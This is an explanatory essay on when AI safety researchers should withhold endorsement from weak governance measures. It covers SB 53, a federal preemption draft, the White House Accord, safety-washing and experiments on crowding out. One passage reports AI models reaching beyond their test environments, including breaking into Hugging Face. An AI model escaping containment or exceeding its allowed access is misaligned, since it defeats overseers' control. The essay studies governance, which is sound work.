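# When AI safety researchers should refuse to endorse weak governance measures

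## What researchers are asked to endorse, and how they can answer

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. They work in universities, nonprofits, government institutes and the AI companies themselves, and are regularly asked to support a rule, pledge or policy that someone else has written. Often they think the proposal is a weak measure, or half-measure, meaning that it does much less than the risk requires. An endorsement is any public act that lends an expert's name to a measure or an institution, such as signing a statement, being quoted in a press release or sitting on an advisory board. Researchers disagree about when to refuse an endorsement, mainly because a weak measure can help bring about a stronger one or take its place.

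### Why anyone wants an expert's name

Suppose a company announces that it has tested a new model and found that it gives no real help to someone building a biological weapon. To check this, an outsider would need the test questions, a record of how hard the testers tried to get dangerous knowledge out of the model, access to a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and enough biology to judge whether an answer would be useful in a laboratory. A legislator, a pension fund deciding whether to buy the company's shares, and a newspaper reader have none of these.

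California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with a framework that describes its practices only in cursory terms (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*), while its competitors typically publish much fuller ones. Knowing that a company obeys the law is therefore not enough to tell whether its framework is serious, so people who cannot judge the content ask who vouches for it.

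Requests for endorsement come from legislators, governors and companies. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Obernolte said the sponsors wanted to hear from experts, among others, before formally introducing a bill. An expert who responds may improve the text and may also supply praise for the sponsors to quote. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding predecessor of SB 53, in September 2024 and then commissioned a report on frontier AI to guide later legislation. Companies need the public to trust them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed at the White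 House in September 2026 that the industry had to build public confidence in its technology.

Most of the measures that experts are asked to endorse are weak for a political reason. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier models, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that duty. Legislators removed a requirement to bring in outside evaluators from both New York's RAISE Act and SB 53 before the governors signed them, though Illinois kept it. A researcher who will back only an adequate measure may therefore wait a long time, and one who joins late in the process will often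 see the text after legislators have removed its strongest clause.

### Four kinds of weak measure

The measures in dispute fall into four kinds.

- Voluntary commitments are promises by companies that no law enforces, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 or the White House Accord of September 2026, which, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, report, six US companies signed.
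- Company safety policies are a developer's own published rules on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards; Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.
- Weak statutes are binding laws whose duties fall well short of the risk.
- Weak federal laws that override stronger state ones bind companies too, but they also remove rules that other legislatures have made or might make. Lawyers call this overriding preemption.

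It matters a good deal who can change a measure's terms. A company can abandon a voluntary commitment if it accepts some bad press, and it can rewrite its safety policy whenever its leadership chooses. Companies also help write the commitments they sign. CSIS, a think tank, thinks the Seoul text, which 20 leading AI companies signed, probably grew out of weeks of negotiation with them. It does not see this as proof of bad faith, since a company may want light rules so that it can fit its safeguards to its own products. A statute is harder to escape, but the recent state laws rely heavily on company policies. They require a developer to write and publish a framework, so much of what the laws achieve depends on what the developer puts in that framework.

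Not everyone would call SB 53 weak or object to its weakness. Bullock, whose own research concerns severe risks from AI, approves of its light touch and treats xAI's thin framework as a known drawback. Calling a law weak is a judgement that depends on an estimate of the danger, so two competent researchers who disagree about the danger will judge the same law differently.

Preemptive laws raise the stakes of an endorsement because they can block state laws on matters they don't themselves regulate. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In exchange, it offered substantive federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks covering risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and would face penalties of up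 to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the bill would turn the present floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. It is uncertain how many state laws the draft would override. Bullock notes that "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute, so courts would have no firm precedent for interpreting it.

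Sponsors usually defend bills that preempt state AI laws as a way to replace a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte and his colleague Scott Franklin gave that reason again in July 2026 for their FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Preemption can also come with strong federal duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senate negotiators were working on in September 2026, which would override state AI laws but also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A researcher who opposed every preemptive bill on principle would have to oppose that one too, even though a power to block releases goes further than any of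 the state laws.

### Six answers to one pledge

In a hypothetical case, four AI companies draw up a Safe Release Pledge. Each promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it, and to publish a summary of the results. The companies design and run the tests themselves, no outsider sees the full results, and the pledge does not specify what happens when a model does badly. They invite a biosecurity researcher, who sits on one company's advisory board, to comment on the day of the announcement. Her possible replies range from full support to a complete break.

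| Answer | What she would write |
|---|---|
| Endorse as adequate | "With this pledge, the companies have dealt properly with the risk of biological misuse." |
| Support while saying it is insufficient | "I support the pledge because some testing is better than none. It does not make release safe, since the companies mark their own work." |
| Support only if amended | "I will sign if an outside laboratory runs the tests and a bad result stops the release. Without those two changes I do not support it." |
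| Stay silent | Nothing. She declines the invitation and does not return reporters' calls. |
| Oppose publicly | "A company could keep this pledge and still release a model that failed its test. Governments should not accept it." |
| Leave or boycott | "I have resigned from the advisory board, and I will not work with these companies until they accept outside testing." |

A researcher can support a measure while calling it insufficient, or support it only if it is amended. These answers can sound alike because both contain praise and criticism, but only the second means the researcher will withdraw support if the sponsor ignores the criticism. A sponsor who wants the researcher's name on the measure therefore has a reason to negotiate only if the researcher has set a condition.

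Silence is harder to interpret because outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher is still thinking, has signed a confidentiality agreement, or does not care. Some researchers choose silence so they can tell the company what is wrong with the pledge without making the disagreement public.

Real replies rarely fit a single row of the table. When the Obernolte–Trahan draft appeared, Carson opposed its preemption clause outright as a "generational mistake", and his group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to reject a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that it fell short of what safety required and did not justify overriding the states. His reply opposed the draft overall, but a sponsor could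 quote either the praise or the criticism.

Bullock's position is a clear case of support only if amended. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but concluded that it should not pass as written because the preemption clause made it harmful on balance. He thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. He predicted that most of the AI safety community would come to support the bill or be neutral if its sponsors made clear that it displaced only the few state laws on catastrophic risk that it replaced. Trahan's office had already signalled that it might fix two other defects he named, the thin protection for whistleblowers and the lack of a clear penalty for a developer who ignores its auditor.

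### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the usual vocabulary for the choice between objecting and leaving in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines how customers and members respond when a firm or organisation gets worse. In *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) later defined exit as withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as trying to improve it through communication, and stressed that the two do not exclude each other. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, and the 1970 book argues that it gives critics' complaints time to have some effect.

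Hirschman argued that exit can both strengthen and weaken voice. Managers listen more closely to a critic who might credibly leave. But when leaving is easy, people may not bother to argue, and those who care most about quality tend to go first. His example was the Nigerian state railway, which kept performing badly even though it competed with road haulage. The shippers who would have complained most loudly had moved their goods to trucks, and the lost business had little effect on the railway because public money covered its deficits. On this account, organisations improve most readily when leaving is possible but not too easy.

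The researcher on the invented company's advisory board can strengthen her demand for outside testing by threatening to resign, but only if the company believes she would leave and would mind losing her. If she has threatened twice and stayed both times, the company is unlikely to take another threat seriously. If every member who shares her worries resigns at once, the remaining members will be those least likely to object to the next pledge. Loyalty may lead her to stay and press for changes, but it may also keep her there long after pressing has stopped working, which can be hard to recognize while she is still on the board.

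Researchers differ from customers in two ways. Hirschman generally assumed that leaving is easy unless loyalty makes it hard, while complaining takes time, effort and perhaps money. For a researcher employed by an AI company, leaving may well be harder than complaining, because resigning means giving up a salary and access to unreleased models, whereas signing an open letter takes a minute, though it may annoy the employer. Leaving also does less to protect the researcher. A customer who changes brands no longer has to put up with the bad product, but someone who quits an AI company over safety is still exposed to whatever the company builds. Hirschman recognised this problem in public goods such as education, where a parent who moves a child to a private school still has to live in a society that the public schools have shaped. In such cases, the value of leaving depends mostly on whether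 it changes what the organisation does.

### Two ways to be wrong

A researcher asked to support a governance measure can err by backing one that would displace a better measure, or by rejecting one that would have helped.

The Obernolte–Trahan draft carried both risks. If experts had helped pass it unamended, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development for three years, including the power to require outside audits, as Illinois had just done. The replacement would have depended on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had generally signalled scepticism about AI safety, as Bullock observes. But Bullock also explains the risk of rejecting the draft outright. Regulators cannot build technical expertise in days or months, and he thinks the federal government may need it at some point in the next ten years, possibly within two. On June 12, 2026, the government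 used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Officials had to improvise with powers designed for other purposes, and Anthropic got no due process. A federal statute would leave legal powers in place for when officials wanted to use them, even if an unwilling department administered it badly at first.

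Both errors are hard to recognise afterwards, because each involves a comparison with a law that never existed. No one can show that a failed bill would have worked, or that a better bill would have followed if the one that passed had been rejected. Staying silent does not avoid the problem, since a bill can pass for lack of expert objections or fail for lack of expert support.

The first error also works differently for different kinds of measures. A voluntary pledge leaves every legislature free to act, so it can displace a better rule only if people come to believe they no longer need one. This fear is behind the charge of safety-washing, which means presenting work, pledges or a company as making AI safer when they do little to reduce the risk. An expert's signature makes that belief more likely. A preemptive federal law, once passed, displaces state rules by legal force, whatever people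 believe. An expert who backed it while calling it insufficient cannot bring those rules back by repeating the criticism.

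## Judging how much a measure does, and spotting safety-washing

An announcement is a poor guide to how much a measure will do. Six questions help a researcher estimate the measure's effect before deciding whether to endorse it.

1. What must the company or agency do?
2. By when must it do it?
3. Who checks?
4. What does a breach cost?
5. Who can change the terms?
6. What outcome would be different without the measure?

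A reader can usually answer all but the last of these questions from the text of the measure. Answering the last requires predicting what the company would do without the measure. That question matters most, because a company can make precise, checkable promises to do what it was going to do anyway.

### The White House Accord, question by question

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. The document is two pages long, and one page is for signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should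 ensure that the models do not break into computer systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that someone fixes the faults it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports.

These duties concern processes and offices. None of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model, so two companies could both comply even if one released a system that the other thought far too risky.

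The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on in early December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company that signs a contract with an auditor on December 30 will have met the hiring deadline even if the auditor starts a year later.

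Each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The government will also do some checking. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord, and the defence undersecretary Emil Michael will build a system through which companies report breaches and other incidents. Incident reports should help officials learn where controls have failed, but they are less useful for judging controls that have not yet come under strain.

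Breaching the Accord carries no penalty. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump himself called the agreement "morally binding". The task force's leaders warned in October that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting that week. By contrast, the Senate draft under negotiation in September would have let the government block unsafe models. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that companies do have reason to fear an annoyed government, but every AI company faces that threat whether or not it signed, so little of it comes from the Accord.

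The signatories control most of the terms. They write their own minimum standards, they have agreed to meet regularly to decide best practice, and any of them could rewrite its own promises, as Anthropic did when it weakened its pledge to pause. The terms can also get stricter. The task force got dates into an agreement that had none in about ten weeks, and the Accord acknowledges that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

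The Accord's effect on outcomes is harder to judge. Its clause on hacking followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments. Duball also relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security for months before one of these incidents, in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A board committee that hears directly from internal teams and outside auditors would let such concerns reach the board without going through executives, which is a real improvement if the committee acts on them. But OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders about legal claims, so the companies had reasons to improve their containment without the Accord.

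By these answers, the Accord is a weak measure with one substantial part, the outside audit. Commentators agree more about its contents than about its value. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step because it points towards a standard for self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. People's views on whether self-regulation can work will determine whether they give the Accord credit for its structure or look first at its lack of a penalty.

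### Where the charge of safety-washing comes from

A weak measure becomes safety-washing when someone presents it as doing more for safety than it does. The word is modelled on greenwashing, which means making a product or company look kinder to the environment than it is. Some people working on AI ethics were already using the term "safety-washing" around 2018. It caught on among AI safety researchers in online discussions in 2022, when money and attention were flowing into their field and companies had more to gain from looking careful. That year, one start-up was training models to operate every kind of software and advertised this as the safest route to general intelligence. It seems to have argued that the models would learn people's preferences along the way. The work would clearly make AI more capable, but it was much less clear that AI would become safer as a result.

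A truthful claim about a useful act can still be greenwashing. Hotels that ask guests to reuse their towels probably save some water, and some of the managers no doubt care about that. But the requests also cut the laundry bill, and they may leave guests thinking that the hotel has dealt with its effect on the environment. Similarly, an AI company can hire a real safety team and put its members forward for interviews, but give them no power to stop a release. The public then worries less, and the company has less reason to do anything expensive. Researchers can fool themselves too, because it is easy to excuse a measure that does little by saying that it builds the field or earns them a say in later decisions. Such indirect benefits are sometimes large, but they are very hard to check.

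Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, extend the worry from publicity to law. They argue that companies can use evaluations, alignment techniques and open model releases to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. A company may also argue that its data handling falls outside existing rules because it uses a privacy technique such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place. Such techniques can help companies avoid regulation even when they work. For example, a lobbyist can cite a test that reliably catches dangerous models as a reason not to require such tests by law. Yew and Judge describe how this can happen but don't measure how often it has kept a law from passing.

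### A statistical version for research claims

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave the word a narrower meaning that researchers can test with data. AI developers often report progress on safety benchmarks, standard sets of tasks meant to measure properties such as honesty or fairness. If scores on such a benchmark rise simply because models become more capable, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as a safety advance.

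To measure capability, they took 26 chat models and collected each one's scores on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics and medical exam questions. They rescaled every test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models, and arranged the results in a matrix *B* with one row per model and one column per test. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. With those weights written as *PC*₁, the capability score of model *i* is

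(*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

which means multiplying each of the model's rescaled results by the weight for that test and adding them up. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest in the set, scored 4.85, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

They then ranked the same models by their results on a safety benchmark and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to be less safe. Ren and colleagues treat anything under 40% as low. For comparison, scores on the math sections of the two main American college entrance tests correlate at 81.5%, and the capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average.

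Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences correlated highly with capability. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-turn questions, correlated at 78.7% with capability and at 79.8% with the computation used to train the model. Chatbot Arena, in which users choose between the answers of two anonymous models, correlated at 62.1% and 61.5%. So a developer that used more computation in training could expect better "alignment" scores. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for many other safety benchmarks, and found it hard to predict which ones would have them. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

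A high correlation undermines the claim that safety research, rather than general progress, produced an improvement. The property being measured can still be important, since a model that understands instructions better may cause fewer accidents. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark measures a property worth having.

The method tests claims about research. It can't be applied to policies such as an audit requirement or the Accord, because it relies on a principal component analysis of benchmark scores from 26 models, which policies don't have. But the same doubt applies to both, because a company can take credit for a pledge or a benchmark result when the improvement would have happened anyway.

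### What earlier promises delivered

The Accord had a predecessor in the eight voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people attack their models to find flaws, to share information about risks, to label AI-generated content and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit to which most of the *Safetywashing* team belonged, welcomed the commitments. At that point it could judge only the promises, because the companies had no record yet of keeping or breaking them.

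Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded as an excerpt from the original text, and scored all 16 companies against every indicator. A company got a point if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, with leaks and press reports excluded.

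The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst by far on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on it, including Meta and Nvidia, which have since signed the Accord.

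A zero may mean that a company did nothing or that it acted without disclosing it, so the scores don't show that the companies kept about half their commitments. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of how they guard against theft. Some signatories also had little to guard, because they mostly use models that others develop. Wang and colleagues blame part of this on the design of the commitments. The wording was vague, companies in very different businesses made the same promises, and nobody set up a way to monitor them. They suggest that signatories of future commitments report after about six months on what they did about each promise. The scope was also odd, since the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best model.

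The scores also don't account for what companies would have done without the commitments. OpenAI may have tested its models because it promised to, or it might have tested them anyway. To find out, researchers would have to compare it with similar companies that promised nothing.

Researchers have made that comparison for an older scheme. The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with their neighbours. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used public data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical firms. Dirtier firms were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox took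 this as a sign of how hard self-regulation is without explicit penalties, because a firm can benefit from the group's good reputation while leaving the work to others.

The result does not prove that joining slowed members' progress, because members and non-members differed in other ways, and firms that expect trouble with their emissions may well be the keenest to join. But it does make it hard to argue that the programme sped up that progress. The closest lesson for the Accord is that, without a penalty, Responsible Care's detailed codes and its industry's need to repair its reputation after a disaster were not enough to put members ahead.

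### Putting a size on a measure

A researcher can often replace the vague word "weak" with a rough number by choosing an outcome, forecasting it with and without the measure, and taking the difference.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI development, gave a median estimate that this would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of a six-week delay. The effect is much shorter than the delay partly because the company's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors do not stop.

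Anyone who took "six weeks" to mean that the world gained six weeks would overestimate the gain by a factor of fourteen or more. The delay could still be valuable, because Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, which days of postponement don't measure. If the extra time made the model harder to steal, the right measure of that benefit would be the change in the chance of theft, but nobody has published a figure for it.

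The same procedure works on the Accord. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without the Accord or any new precautions, test models would get loose in outside systems ten times next year. The companies, embarrassed and facing lawsuits, tighten their testing on their own and prevent five of these incidents. The Accord's outside auditors then prevent one more by finding the faults that would have caused it. A press release could truthfully say that incidents had fallen from ten to four since the Accord, but the Accord would have prevented only one of the six. The real numbers are unknown, and anyone's guesses will be rough. Writing the guesses down still helps, because two researchers who disagree about the Accord can then see whether they disagree about what the companies would have done anyway or about how good the auditors will be.

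### When the charge is unfair

Some people in AI safety dislike the word safety-washing because it can fit anything. Critics can accuse a company of recklessness if it publishes no safety policy and of safety-washing if it does. Greenwashing is easier to prove because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions, whereas researchers disagree about what would make advanced AI safe. People can then use the charge of safety-washing to attack anyone who sees the problem differently. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is remote and works on biased medical software is making AI safer by any ordinary meaning of the words, and has not deceived anybody by saying so.

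Much of this objection is right, and critics should use the word "safety-washing" more strictly. The charge combines two claims, that a measure does little and that someone has presented it as doing more. Critics should be able to support each separately. At the White House in September, Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Taken by itself, that is a fair description of a weak measure. A company would be safety-washing if it told legislators that the Accord had made model releases safe, or if it cited its auditor's name without revealing how little the auditor had seen.

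Critics can also state in advance what would change their minds. The best evidence for a measure is a decision that put the company at a disadvantage and that it probably would not have made otherwise, such as holding back a model because of an auditor's finding. A published audit would help if it described the auditor's access and included unwelcome results. A difference between signatories and comparable companies that did not sign would also help. King and Lenox looked for such a difference in the chemical industry and did not find one. The absence of such evidence means little in the first weeks, but more after a year. The task force's 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the deadline for minimum standards. By then outsiders may know which auditors the companies have hired, and can start asking what those auditors are allowed to see.

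## Estimating whether a weak measure blocks or prepares a stronger one

A weak measure can change the chance that a stronger one follows, and this effect can matter more than the harm the weak measure prevents directly. It may crowd out the stronger measure by making it less likely, or serve as a stepping stone by making it more likely. Suppose a pledge prevents one serious incident a year, and a law under discussion would prevent six more. The pledge then does more harm than good if it lowers the law's chance of passing by more than about 17 percentage points (one in six).

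Researchers have to estimate how likely a weak measure is to block or prepare a stronger one, because the text of a bill doesn't show this. The estimate has to come from an account of how one measure affects the next, experiments on opinion, and what followed earlier weak measures.

### How crowding out works

Politicians seldom impose costly rules on a powerful industry without pressure, and a weak measure can relieve that pressure. People who read that AI companies have agreed to outside audits may reasonably turn to other worries, and a foundation funding a campaign may decide that the campaign has won.

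A measure can also take AI off the legislative agenda without changing anyone's mind about the danger. Committee members who have spent a year negotiating an AI bill and taken credit for it will be reluctant to reopen the subject the following year, even if most of them think the law falls short.

Companies can then argue that the problem is already being handled. Writing for Stanford's Graduate School of Business (2019), the political economist Neil Malhotra describes self-regulation as partly a signal to citizens, activists and politicians that firms are solving the problem themselves and that burdensome rules are unnecessary.

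A preemption clause can block stronger measures without changing anyone's opinion, so an opinion survey is little help in judging its effect. The wording of the clause matters much more.

### Why an industry restrains itself

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives a formal economic account of why companies would accept limits that no law requires. Consumers who want a law have to inform themselves, organise and lobby. Companies can therefore prevent a law by giving the public only part of what it would provide, as long as the rest is not worth the effort of a campaign.

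A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. Let a strict law be worth 100 to the public, and let the campaign to win it cost 30. If companies do nothing, people campaign and end up with 70. If companies make voluntary changes worth 71, the law would add only 29, which is less than the campaign costs, so people stay at home. In general, people campaign only if

value of the law − value of the voluntary measure > cost of the campaign

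and companies look for the cheapest voluntary measure that reverses the inequality.

In this example, the weak measure leaves the public slightly better off, at 71 instead of 70, and the companies escape the law. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which both sides gain in this way once one counts the costs of influencing policy. They also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation, measured by membership in conservation groups, grew. Because the companies held back under pressure, an expert who helps remove that pressure may also remove their reason for holding back.

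The public gains only if it knows what the voluntary measure is worth. If people believe a pledge is worth 71 when it is worth 20, they call off a campaign that would have left them with 70, and so lose 50. Expert endorsements are one of the main sources of such beliefs. The measure also has to last, since a company may weaken its promises after the campaign has disbanded, and the campaigners would then have to organise again. Finally, the people who bear the risk have to be able to campaign. An AI catastrophe could harm people in other countries and people not yet born, who take no part in lobbying the California legislature.

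Even a valuable voluntary measure can cause delays. In a later model, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, which covers regulators, companies and boycotts together, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A two-year delay is probably more serious for AI than for most industries, because the AI models that a rule would cover change so much in that time.

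A weak measure sometimes appears to block a stronger one when it doesn't. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, points out that governments may turn to voluntary agreements when political opposition has already made an environmental tax infeasible. An observer who sees an agreement and no tax might conclude that the agreement prevented the tax, but refusing to endorse the agreement would not have produced one, because the opposition would have remained. This possibility makes most historical cases of apparent crowding out hard to interpret, which is a good reason to look at experiments, where researchers decide who hears about the weak measure.

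### What the experiments found

The experiments closest to AI governance concern companies that limit their own pollution. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found that relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, environmental activists and government officials less inclined to seek much tougher government regulation. Activists and officials presumably know more about pollution than most voters do, so their reaction suggests that knowledge of a subject offers little protection against this effect. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. Having six signatories therefore makes the White House Accord a better pledge but also a more convincing substitute for a law.

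After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan encouraged households to save electricity. Seth Werfel, then a graduate student at Stanford, surveyed about 12,000 people in Japan about their support for a higher tax on carbon emissions. Half of them also got a checklist of energy-saving actions and marked the ones they did at home. People with the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax, according to Kubota (2017), in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*. When Werfel later gave the checklist to about 200 people who had not seen it before, those who ticked the most boxes turned most sharply against government action. A checklist with a single, very easy action had no effect. Werfel thinks that people who felt they had done enough did not want the government to make them do more.

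David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein came closer to testing a choice between a weak and a strong policy in six experiments published in 2019. The weak policy was a default, under which electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The strong policy was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. When the tax was the only policy offered, 70% chose it. That fell to 55% when the default was also offered, even though participants could choose both.

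A larger repetition with 800 people produced smaller drops, of about 8 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But in another experiment, support for the tax fell from 45% to 26% when the green default was available, and did not fall when the second policy was a default for retirement savings. This makes it unlikely that people simply disliked passing two policies at once. The effect also appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked on policy in some way. Of those who considered the tax first, 76% backed it, versus 59% of those who considered the default first.

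The last experiment is the most relevant to what an expert should say. Support for the tax was 70% among people who considered it first and 60% among people who considered the default first. A third group also saw the default first, but learned that it would have only a small effect and that most carbon emissions came from other sources. Support for the tax in that group was 72%, so the crowding out had disappeared. Support for the default hardly changed, at 79% compared with 82%. A researcher who backs a half-measure and explains how little it does may therefore be able to preserve support for the stronger policy without losing much support for the weaker one.

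This is encouraging but rests on one experiment, in which the original drop from 70% to 60% was only borderline statistically significant. The participants also read the explanation just before they made their choice, whereas a voter hears about an AI pledge from a headline, and the pledge's sponsor has an incentive to leave out the expert's explanation. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, suggests another remedy, presenting a small action as a step towards a larger goal. For an AI measure, this would mean naming the stronger rule that should follow.

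Other researchers have looked for crowding out and not found it. Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions*, showed different mixtures of lifestyle changes and government policies to 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students, and then to 625 members of the Australian public. Participants who read mostly or only about lifestyle changes supported government policies as much as the others did. However, Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, in which information about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy in agriculture.

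Who pays for a policy may explain part of the disagreement. *Moderating spillover* (2021) found that thinking about one's own green behaviour reduced support for climate policy only when the costs fell on individuals instead of industry, and when people had not connected the behaviour with their values. A carbon tax raises people's bills, while an audit of an AI company does not, at least not visibly, so voters have less reason to use a pledge as an excuse to oppose one. Crowding out through public opinion may therefore be weaker for AI than for climate. This argument is weaker for activists and officials, who did respond to voluntary programmes when companies would have paid for the stricter rules.

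Surveys about AI support the first part of that guess. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, respondents on average preferred government authority over AI to private authority, although Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, respondents preferred required review of AI to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

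The same poll also shows how much support a middle option can take from a strong one. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of the voters chose a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, but only 21% chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. The AI Policy Institute worded the ban identically in both questions. Researchers who think that only a ban would be adequate could call this crowding out, while those who think that good standards would be enough could say that voters chose the better policy.

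These studies surveyed people, usually within minutes of their reading about a policy, and most concern climate. None followed an actual law. A 15-point drop in public support does not mean a 15-point drop in the chance that a bill passes, because the legislature might ignore the change, or the bill might have depended on those voters. The experiments make crowding out plausible, especially among people who believe that the weak measure works, but they don't show how much a weak measure changes a stronger one's chance of passing.

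### How a weak measure prepares the way

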